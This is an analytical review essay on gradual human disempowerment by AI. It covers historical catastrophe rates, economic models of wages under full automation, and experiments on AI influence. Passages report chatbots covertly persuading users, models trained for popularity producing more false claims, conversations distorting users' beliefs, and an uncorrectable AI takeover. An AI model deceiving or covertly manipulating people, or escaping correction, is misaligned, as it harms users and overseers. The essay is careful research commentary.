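Drago and Laine describe an older case, from work by McInnes and colleagues on how technology shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have good weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers. Power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell. The historian Ian Morris similarly argues that farming favoured rigid hierarchies, while industry rewarded states with educated workers and efficient markets.

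These cases support the idea of implicit alignment, but there have been very few transitions on this scale, and each changed many other things too. None removed the need for human work, so they are much weaker evidence about the effects of needing no people than about the effects of needing more or fewer.

### Greenhouse gases and nuclear warheads

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons, which both built up through many smaller steps. She also quotes Ord on how much the two differ. Nuclear weapons came from an unexpected scientific breakthrough, a few governments control them, and they pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe. Climate change comes from the choices of everyone in the world. Ord thinks it is certain to cause some level of catastrophe, and that the main uncertainty is how bad it will be.

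The air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialization and now contains more than 420. Small emissions add up because every tonne enters the same atmosphere and contributes to the same warming. AI harms have no similar shared mechanism. A deepfake in one country and a lost job in another may both weaken society, but anyone who argues that such harms add up has to show how they combine.

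Nuclear risk does not depend only on the number of weapons either. The world probably came closest to nuclear war in 1962, when it had fewer than half as many warheads as in 1986, although Kasirzadeh suggests that each new weapon subtly raises tension. Governments have since cut the total from its 1986 peak of more than 60,000 to about 12,000. They did so even though each side had feared falling behind the other, so a build-up driven by competition can be reversed. AI would be harder to limit in the same way, because two governments owned nearly all the warheads and could check on each other, whereas many companies use AI and anyone who has a model's files can copy them.

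Only farming comes close to fitting all three claims about an AI catastrophe, and farming was not an existential catastrophe.

| Comparison | Slow? | Global? | Unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil states | Yes, over decades | No, countries differ widely | No, Norway largely escaped |
| Horses | Yes, about 45 years in the United States | Partly, since many poor farmers still use them | Yes for the horses, but not for their owners |
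| Indigenous peoples | Sometimes, though conquest and epidemics could be sudden | No | No, colonists could have acted differently |
| Aristocrats | Yes, except in revolutions | No | Only in the weak sense that none could stop it alone |
| Farming | Yes, over millennia | Almost | Yes for Stone Age people |
| Industrialization | Yes, over generations | Almost | In the weak sense, though laws reduced the harm |
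| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Some warming is, but the worst is not |
| Nuclear weapons | The build-up was, but a war would be sudden | Possibly, through effects on climate and harvests | No, governments dismantled most warheads |

### Counting catastrophes since 1500

People can easily find a comparison that suits a conclusion they have already reached. To guard against this, forecasters often begin by choosing a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one they want to predict, and counting how often the outcome occurred in it.

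In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2022), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt took death tolls for wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour from Wikipedia and divided each by the world's population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity. The Bengal famine, with three million deaths, would pass this threshold, but the Irish famine would narrowly miss it. Steinhardt then kept only the events that killed at least 1 per cent in less than a decade, which left eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of these seventeen have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Today, 1 per cent of humanity is about 80 million people.

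Larger catastrophes are too rare to count reliably, so Steinhardt fitted a curve to the data. The chance of a catastrophe was roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity it killed. An event that killed 10 per cent of humanity should therefore be about a tenth as likely as one that killed 1 per cent. That gives it a chance of 0.2 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 25 years. The curve can't continue all the way to extinction, because it would put the risk of extinction at one in 5,000 a year, and at that rate our species would almost certainly not have lasted 200,000 years.

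Many of these disasters had several causes. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China grew out of unrest over famine, and many of its victims died of hunger and disease. Steinhardt's longer list counts it twice, once as a war and once as a famine. Bad harvests had also weakened Europe's population before the Black Death. These cases are fairly good evidence for one of Kasirzadeh's assumptions, that one kind of harm can make the next one deadlier, but humanity recovered every time.

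The rate of catastrophes may have changed as well. Nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century were large enough for the longer list, but only one in the second half. The number of major wars fell from five to one. Steinhardt hopes that better farming has reduced famine for good, but he is less confident that peace between the great powers will last.

A more basic limitation of the count as evidence about a slow catastrophe is that the shorter list excludes anything that took a decade or more. It contains none of the longer list's six cases of forced labour. Both lists count only deaths, so neither would include a people that lost its land and government but mostly survived. The figure of 2 per cent a year is therefore a rate for fairly sudden disasters and doesn't measure how often gradual ones happen.

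### Which past cases resemble AI

Estimates of AI risk depend greatly on the reference class. The rough figures below use four different classes, and they do not all measure the same outcome, which makes them harder to compare.

| AI as an example of | The record | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The dangers of an ordinary year | Steinhardt's curve | A 5 per cent chance in 25 years of an event that kills 10 per cent of people |
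| Natural dangers to a species | About one extinction per species per million years | A 0.0025 per cent chance of extinction in 25 years |
| Dangerous new technologies | No human extinctions | A chance of extinction of about 8 per cent if we count ten such technologies, or 1 per cent if we count a hundred |
| The arrival of a more capable species | About 34 per cent of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago | About a one-in-three chance of extinction, over thousands of years |

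The figures for technologies come from a rule for estimating the chance of events that have never happened. If something has not happened in *n* trials, its estimated chance of happening in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). With ten dangerous technologies, this is one in twelve. But nobody can say how many technologies belong on the list. Gunpowder and nuclear weapons probably do, the steam engine much less clearly, and adding safer inventions lowers the estimate for AI without providing any information about AI.

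Many large mammals died out as people spread across the world. The climate was changing too, but Steinhardt concludes that hunting was probably the main cause outside islands. Most predators can't exterminate their prey, because when the prey becomes scarce the predators starve and the prey recovers. People could eat other foods, so they could keep killing the large animals until none were left. They could do this without intending to, as long as hunting kept births below deaths for long enough.

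The extinction of the mammoths parallels the loss of implicit alignment, since the hunted animals lost their protection once the hunters no longer depended on them. It also shows that an extinction can be slow and unplanned. But people can design AI, test it before they use it and pass laws about it, at least for now, while mammoths had no such control over their hunters.

Steinhardt thinks AI resembles several past causes of catastrophe because it can copy itself and might learn to coordinate in much larger groups than people can, but he also notes that no earlier technology has directly caused a catastrophe on the scale he counts. His curve, based on the historical record, gives a 5 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He adds 10 percentage points for AI, so two-thirds of the total comes from his own judgement.

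The rate of catastrophes can be measured per year or per doubling of the world economy. The economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries. If catastrophes depend on economic growth rather than on years, a decade now should bring many more than a decade in 1500 did. Steinhardt sees no sign of this in his data, though he would like someone to study it more carefully.

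### What survival so far can rule out

Humanity's survival so far is useful evidence only about dangers that people have faced for a long time. If the yearly chance of extinction is *p*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>. With a yearly risk of one in 87,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years. With a risk of one in 14,000, it would have had less than one chance in a million. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes that the yearly risk from nature is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000.

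Only survivors can do the calculation, so they will always find that their ancestors survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of this bias with several models and found that it usually made little difference. If the risk had been high, most of the few species that lived long enough to ask the question would have asked it early, with only a short history behind them. The bias would undermine the calculation if a species always needed nearly 200,000 years to produce anyone who could study the matter, but they consider that implausible.

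They also warn that the result doesn't apply to risks our ancestors never faced, and the same formula shows why. The world has had nuclear weapons for 81 years, which by the one-in-ten standard makes a yearly extinction risk above about 3 per cent unlikely. ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, so our survival since then makes only a yearly risk above about 44 per cent unlikely. Even this assumes that the risk is constant and that its victims die at once. If AI took thirty years to ruin humanity, people's survival into the twenty-ninth year would not show that they were safe.

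Permanent disempowerment is even harder to estimate from history. Many empires and dictatorships have ruled people who had almost no influence over them, and most of those regimes have fallen. But all of them needed soldiers, farmers and officials, and none controlled the whole world, so their subjects could refuse to cooperate and their rivals could attack. A worldwide AI economy that needed no human work would have neither weakness, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how long it would last.

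## Economic models of a world that no longer needs human work

Economists study an economy that runs without human work by making assumptions about it and calculating what would happen to wages, since there is no such economy to observe. Much of the recent debate starts from a model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. Most of the disagreement is about whether the model's assumptions will hold.

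### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers ranks near the bottom, while walking over rough ground ranks much higher, although people find it easy. As computing power grows, machines become able to do tasks further up the ranking, and only people can do the rest.

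Korinek and Suh answer the usual objection, that technology creates new jobs, by arguing that new jobs are new combinations of old tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, and judging the result. If AI can do all the small tasks, it can also do any job made up of them.

Automation pushes wages in two directions. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, because the economy needs some of every task. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, so that each worker is less scarce. A simple case of the model shows how the balance changes. With one unit of labour, *K* units of capital (meaning machines and equipment), and a share Φ of tasks that machines can do,

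output = 1 / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²) and wage = output² × (1 − Φ)².

The formulas hold until Φ reaches *K*/(*K* + 1). After that there are more workers than the human-only tasks need, so some of them have to compete directly with machines, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital. With ten units of capital, the formulas give these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
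|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

As the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 70 to 91 per cent, output grows by half while the wage falls by almost four-fifths. Wages reach their lowest level at that point, even though machines still can't do the remaining 9 per cent.

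Investment can prevent this, because more machines make workers scarce again. At 90 per cent automation, doubling the capital to 20 units would raise the wage from 1.2 to 3.9. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) states that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete.

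They simulated four versions of the race. When machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep rising, much as they have for a century. When machines take over everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last version, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves an endless supply of harder ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

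Wages can therefore collapse for any of three reasons. First, human tasks may have a maximum difficulty, so that machines eventually do them all. Second, automation may be too fast. With the values used in the simulations and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages rise indefinitely if machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and rise fastest at 9 per cent. Third, the economy may depend on something investment can't increase, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh gave such a resource a tenth of all income, wages peaked after about ten years even at the slow historical pace of automation.

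Under other assumptions, the collapse does not happen or is reversed. AI might speed up research so much that pay rises even as workers' share of income shrinks. Society might reserve enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest. A government could also slow automation down. In one simulation, it starts doing this in the fourteenth year and wages then grow exponentially, but the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. A country with rivals might not accept that loss.

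### Would replaceable workers have to be cheap?

In Korinek and Suh's simulations that reach full automation, the wage ends about 64 per cent below its starting value. The economist Philip Trammell has found that this final level is arbitrary. Korinek and Suh fitted their equation to today's economy, then made machines and workers interchangeable while holding one parameter fixed. Holding a different one fixed could have produced almost any wage. Trammell writes that Korinek confirmed there was no particular justification for the choice.

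Trammell also disputes the common intuition that nobody will pay a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do that much, it is very valuable and power plant owners will be well paid for it, but that alone doesn't lower the worker's wage. Adding robots is like adding people, and a country with twice as many people and twice as much equipment pays roughly the same wages.

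Wages fall only if something else goes wrong, such as a shortage of natural resources or investors no longer buying the tools that make workers productive. Suppose some factories employ people and others run without them, and the unstaffed ones become four times as productive. Investors then move their money to the unstaffed factories until the remaining workers' tools earn an equally high return. If a third of the income in the staffed factories goes to the owners of equipment, Trammell's equations imply that wages there halve. Better tools for workers could offset this, so the result depends on which kind of technology improves faster.

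*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a newer model with a more favourable result for wages. It separates work that growth requires, such as producing energy and food, from work that people value but growth doesn't need, perhaps including the arts and hospitality. AI eventually does all of the essential work, alone or alongside people, while people alone may still do some of the rest. In both kinds of work, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. Computing power keeps growing while this limit stays fixed, so workers' share of income falls towards zero.

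Yet total wages don't fall. Restrepo imagines that some workers withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they stay in the wider economy, they must add at least that much to its output, because otherwise total output would be higher if they left. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy, because its inhabitants would have to compete with AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AI to make more land and energy available.

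His guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because he compares AGI with an economy in which people work without computers, the only equipment in his model. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model also end where they would be if workers had no machines, which is why the table begins and ends with a wage of 1.0. The two models therefore agree more than they seem to, and neither rules out a large fall from today's wages, which are high partly because workers have machines.

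In Restrepo's model, the speed of the change depends on whether computing power is scarce. If it is, companies automate work gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each advance can eliminate a kind of work at once, with sudden losses for the people who did it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most advanced agents at the same time. This is about 1 to 5 per cent of the number of workers in the world, though agents can work around the clock. The estimate suggests that companies would automate work gradually if it needs the best models. But the same memory could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, so companies could automate simpler work much faster.

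### Wages too low to live on

Korinek and Suh's model does not include a subsistence wage, the minimum a person needs to survive. Barnett (2025) adds one in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below it within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

His argument adapts an old one about land, with AI replacing population growth. Before the Industrial Revolution, a growing population had to share a fixed amount of farmland, and wages fell until people could barely live on them. Wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. If AI systems can do all human work, that limit no longer holds, and wages can fall to what it costs to run the systems, which may be much less than it costs to feed a person.

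Technological progress could keep wages up for many years, and Barnett thinks it probably will, but it can't continue forever. If productivity grew by only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the shortage of land and energy determines wages.

Invented income shares of 60 per cent for workers, 30 per cent for the owners of equipment and 10 per cent for landowners can illustrate the size of this effect. If AI multiplies the effective number of workers by a thousand and equipment grows in proportion, the wage in Barnett's type of equation falls by half (1,000<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 0.5), so technology would only have to double productivity to make up for it. This supports Trammell's view that scarce resources have little effect on wages near present conditions,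 because their owners receive a small share of income.

But land rent rises about 500-fold, because output grows by about that much while the amount of land stays the same. An hour's pay would therefore rent only a thousandth as much land as before. General technological progress wouldn't help, because it would raise rents and wages together. People who lived on wages could afford more and more of whatever machines make from plentiful materials, but much less of anything that takes a lot of space, including food, unless farmers learned to grow it on far less land.

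Some critics reply that AI is equipment, like a power loom, and that equipment has always raised wages in the long run. That is a good description of AI that still needs people to direct it, but it doesn't answer Barnett, who is writing about systems that could also do the directing. A better reply is that many customers will still want a human doctor or musician. The number of people who could earn a living this way would depend on how much customers had to spend, and by then few customers could be living on wages.

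### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer such fears with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 10 reports or check 20 invoices, while a person can write one report or check 10 invoices. In the time it takes each of them to check one invoice, the AI could write half a report, but the person could write only a tenth of one. Together they therefore produce the most if the person checks invoices.

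Comparative advantage determines who should do which work, but not how much the person earns. If an hour of the AI's time costs $0.40, it can check an invoice for $0.02. Nobody will pay a person more than that, so someone who checks 10 invoices an hour earns at most $0.20 an hour, or $2 for ten hours of work. If food costs $3 a day, the worker can't live on this. If food costs $0.30 a day, the worker can pay for it with an hour and a half of work and have $1.70 left for everything else. As in Sen's account of famine, survival depends on how much food a person's work will buy.

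Wages would be much higher if AI systems were scarce. If an AI system could earn $50 an hour writing reports, its owner wouldn't use it to check 20 invoices an hour for less than $2.50 each. A person checking 10 an hour could then earn $25. In this case, Restrepo's ceiling on wages depends on what the AI could earn elsewhere rather than on its running cost. But such high earnings would also encourage companies to build more AI systems, which would lower the ceiling.

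The ceiling on wages could fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. At that rate, a ceiling of $25 an hour would fall to less than $2 after one year and about $0.15 after two. But Epoch AI measured performance on tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and a plumber's pay won't track the cost of those tasks. For physical work, the ceiling also depends on the cost of robots.

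Food prices would have to fall almost as fast as wages for people to live on their pay. Machines could do the ploughing, harvesting, packing and delivery for very little, so this part of the price might well fall as fast as wages, but the cost of land and energy might rise. The theory of comparative advantage doesn't determine which would matter more.

### Income that doesn't come from work

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, one representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household gets richer, because it gains much more from its investments than it loses in wages. The collapse becomes a disaster only when the workers and the owners of capital are different people, a case the model doesn't cover.

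Barnett doesn't expect people to starve. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, argues that full automation will probably make most people vastly better off even as their wages collapse, because they will have other income. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the yearly return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6 per cent to 40 per cent. At that rate, someone with $2,750 invested could buy $3 of food every day without spending their savings. This supports the optimists, but it doesn't help the many people who have no savings, and it assumes that food doesn't become more expensive.

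Everyone else would need transfers, which look easily affordable. Food at $3 a day for everyone in the world costs about $9 trillion a year, or 8 per cent of current world output. That share would shrink as output grew, as long as food prices didn't rise. In the worst case in the land calculation, food prices rise as fast as output and the share stays at 8 per cent, about what rich countries typically spend on public pensions. That would still leave 92 per cent of a much larger output for everything else, so mass hunger in such an economy would result from who controlled the output.

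Governments would have to change how they raise money. Korinek points out in a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that the tax system relies on people earning wages. A 30 per cent tax on wages collects 18 per cent of output when workers receive 60 per cent of all income, but only 1.5 per cent when they receive 5 per cent. A tax of about 17 per cent on all other income would make up the difference. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing out what it earns.

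Trammell thinks full automation could lead to more redistribution than there is today. Governments now hesitate to tax productive people heavily because those people might work less, but taxing the output of robots wouldn't make the robots work less. This would remove an economic argument against redistribution, though owners would still have an interest in keeping their money, and people who lived on transfers would no longer have the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Their income would depend on decisions by voters, officials or owners, and none of these wage models includes those decisions.

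### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The wage models also assume that people survive. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether humanity should develop AI that can outperform people at all valuable work. Consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year forever without this AI, but if it is developed, it takes over the important decisions and consumption grows by between 5 and 40 per cent a year for as long as people live.

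In the model, humans can die out because the AI has the wrong goals from the start, or because its goals turn out to be wrong later and nobody can correct them. If a takeover is certain and each failure has a 10 per cent chance, the total risk of extinction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. In the more cautious case, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, welfare is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption. It can never exceed 1, so a person who already has a great deal gains almost nothing from growth but could lose everything through extinction. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the planner accepts the following risks:

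| What the planner would accept | Logarithmic utility | More cautious utility |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of immediate extinction | Up to 45% | Up to about 0.001% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | After 42 years or more | After 379 years or more |

The acceptable risk of 0.001 per cent depends heavily on the assumed level of initial consumption. The published results imply that people start out consuming about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. If they started at 50 times that level, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 1 per cent, which is a thousand times higher but still well below many experts' estimates of the danger.

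Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption growing by 30 per cent a year would return to its starting level within seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and this would be true even if the planner were willing to give up much less.

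In one of their cases, which comes closer to a slow catastrophe, the AI's activities have side effects, such as pollution or people's loss of purpose, and the yearly risk of extinction rises as the economy grows. If growth of 30 per cent adds 0.03 percentage points to that risk every year, humanity survives for about 72 years on average. At 5 per cent growth, with the same link between consumption and risk, it survives for about 177. The cautious planner would not accept this kind of risk at any of the growth rates they tried.

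Growiec and Prettner don't derive the probability of any of these disasters. They assume that a takeover is irreversible and that growth can't accelerate dramatically without one. If people could get most of that growth and keep control, the planner would no longer face this choice. The model also can't predict what humanity will do, because no such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner note that a few company leaders may make the decision instead, possibly under pressure from competitors.

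### A simulation of short-sighted government

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives institutions a larger role. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, more important problems. Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention will make this worse, and that governments will rush from one emergency to the next and come to see human deliberation as too slow. In this account, they will hand more decisions to AI, and officials will lose the skills needed to take those decisions back.

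The simulation follows human decision-making capacity, *C*, which is people's ability to question and change what AI systems recommend. Each year,

next year's *C* = this year's *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*).

Here *D* is the share of decisions that governments leave to AI, and *U* is 1 if officials don't use their skills and 0 if they do. When governments delegate everything and officials get no practice, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year, so half of it is gone in less than four years. Sahoo finds that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years if capacity decays more slowly, and 8 to 12 if it decays faster. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay the point of no return to 25 to 35 years. Only a larger redesign, with protected budgets for prevention and some decisions reserved for people, avoids it.

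In Sahoo's equation, capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise, so any lasting delegation must eventually use it up. Sahoo considers the result robust because capacity collapses at every rate of decay tested, but the equation guarantees that collapse. Real governments can hire and train people, and they sometimes rebuild a skill after a failure shows that they need it. Sahoo's own chart has capacity recovering under the full redesign, which this equation can't produce. The simulation therefore shows how long a decline would take if nobody repaired the damage, but it isn't evidence that the decline is unavoidable.

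The decay rates have some basis in studies of outsourcing, lost skills and reliance on AI, although none of those studies measured a government run by AI. Sahoo's historical test is much weaker. He reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. These percentages can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. They would fit a total of about $175 billion, which may be the sum of the prevention and emergency programmes he selected. Even a correct count would show only that funding for prevention fell after a financial crisis, years before governments had advanced AI to delegate to. A better test would compare agencies that have begun to rely on AI with similar ones that haven't, and check whether their staff still catch its mistakes.

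## Experiments and field data on human influence

Gradual disempowerment would begin with changes that researchers can already look for. Companies would hire fewer people, staff would leave more decisions to AI, and the public would take more of its opinions from chatbots. The best evidence so far concerns opinions, because researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots but can't run similar experiments on economies or governments.

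### How far chatbots change people's minds

AI can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a control group who had chatted about something else, people who talked to AI moved about 14 points towards the AI's side. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers moved people about 7 points.

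AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

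When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7, but after four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

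All these people had agreed to take part in a study and talk to a stranger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for a month before the experiment started. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening, such as a question about the economy. Everyone else kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

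| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the full attitude scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support in a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is very small. The change of one percentage point is too small to distinguish from zero.

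One reason the quiet arguments had so little effect is that users rarely saw them. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing remarks are evidently also much less persuasive than a real argument. Among people who did see them, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

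Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as the other group did during the study. A company that offered such a chatbot would risk losing customers who had an alternative.

Eight weeks is short compared with the decades that gradual disempowerment might take, and the long-run effect depends heavily on how long shifts in opinion last. As a rough calculation, suppose a chatbot shifts opinion by one percentage point every eight weeks for ten years. If the shifts never fade, they add up to 65 points. If each shift fades steadily, at the rate that would turn 12.9 points into 1.9 in ten months, the total levels off at about 3. If most of each shift fades but 15 per cent is permanent, the total after ten years is about 10 points, which would decide most elections. Velez and colleagues asked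 users about basic income every week and saw no clear growth in the effect, which is weak evidence against the first case. Their experiment was too short to distinguish between the other two.

Both experiments also test persuasion by somebody who wants a particular result. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture, nobody chooses the message. AI systems repeat whatever spreads, and people gradually come to see their new situation as normal. The voters in the American experiment still had newspapers, friends and other chatbots to compare with one mildly slanted source. Their resistance to that source is good news about covert propaganda by a single company, but it is little evidence about a world where most of those other sources are AI systems too.

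### What people hand over in conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in how people already use AI. They had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, classify 1.5 million conversations that users had with it during a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic during the study, and two of their co-authors had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

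Researchers searched for chatbot conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that went against their values. In severe cases, the chatbot might confirm users' belief in a conspiracy against them, or write every message they sent to someone they were dating. Some users regretted these messages as soon as they sent them, and one typical complaint was "it wasn't me".

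About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. The other two kinds of severe case were rarer. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in about one conversation in 2,100, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those on software.

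Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with people's, and over 95 per cent were within one step on a four-step scale. But they could see only one conversation at a time, so someone who followed bad advice and regretted it a month later would not appear in the figures. The reported rates of actual harm are therefore probably too low, and they may differ for other chatbots.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. People may have begun to trust Claude with more personal matters, or the kinds of people who give ratings may have changed.

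Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the chatbot had the potential to distort their beliefs or take over their decisions, but much less often when they had already acted on its advice and showed regret. This modestly supports the idea that existing systems reward some harmful behaviour, because a company that trained its chatbot purely on immediate approval would encourage more of it. Anthropic's own training may not do this. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that scores answers during training, and it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers.

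But Sharma and colleagues use "disempowerment" in an unusual sense. They judge people's power relative to their situation, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values counts as empowered. By that standard, everyone could be empowered in an economy that had no use for them. A low rate in this study is therefore no evidence against gradual disempowerment, and even a high rate wouldn't be strong evidence for it.

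Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people who work alone. If these teams win, and their human members let the AI decide what matters, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. This seems plausible, but conversations about dating are a poor way to test it. Testing it would require a study of how managers, editors and officials use AI in decisions that affect others.

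### Training AI to win customers and votes

The argument for gradual disempowerment also depends on competition rewarding AI systems for harming people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, built a small version of such a competition. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Another AI model played an audience of 20 different people, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the writers on the messages that won. In one version of the experiment, they also trained them on the reasons the audience gave, with these results:

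| Task | Model | How often the trained model beat the untrained one | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

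El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, and nobody rewarded lying itself, but false claims increased in five of these six cases. They also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and tried a second training method. Across all measures and both methods, the harmful behaviour became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons.

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, so more than 95 per cent of its posts still contained none. Llama's posts became both more popular and more truthful, which shows that models don't have to lie to become more popular. A better summary of the table is that training for popularity usually made the models slightly less honest, and in one case much less honest.

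The simulated audience is an obvious weakness. El and Zou partly addressed it by showing pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 choices (56 per cent). But neither audience could punish a seller for lying. In a real market, a customer who buys a radio because of a false description can return it and complain, and a regulator may fine the seller.

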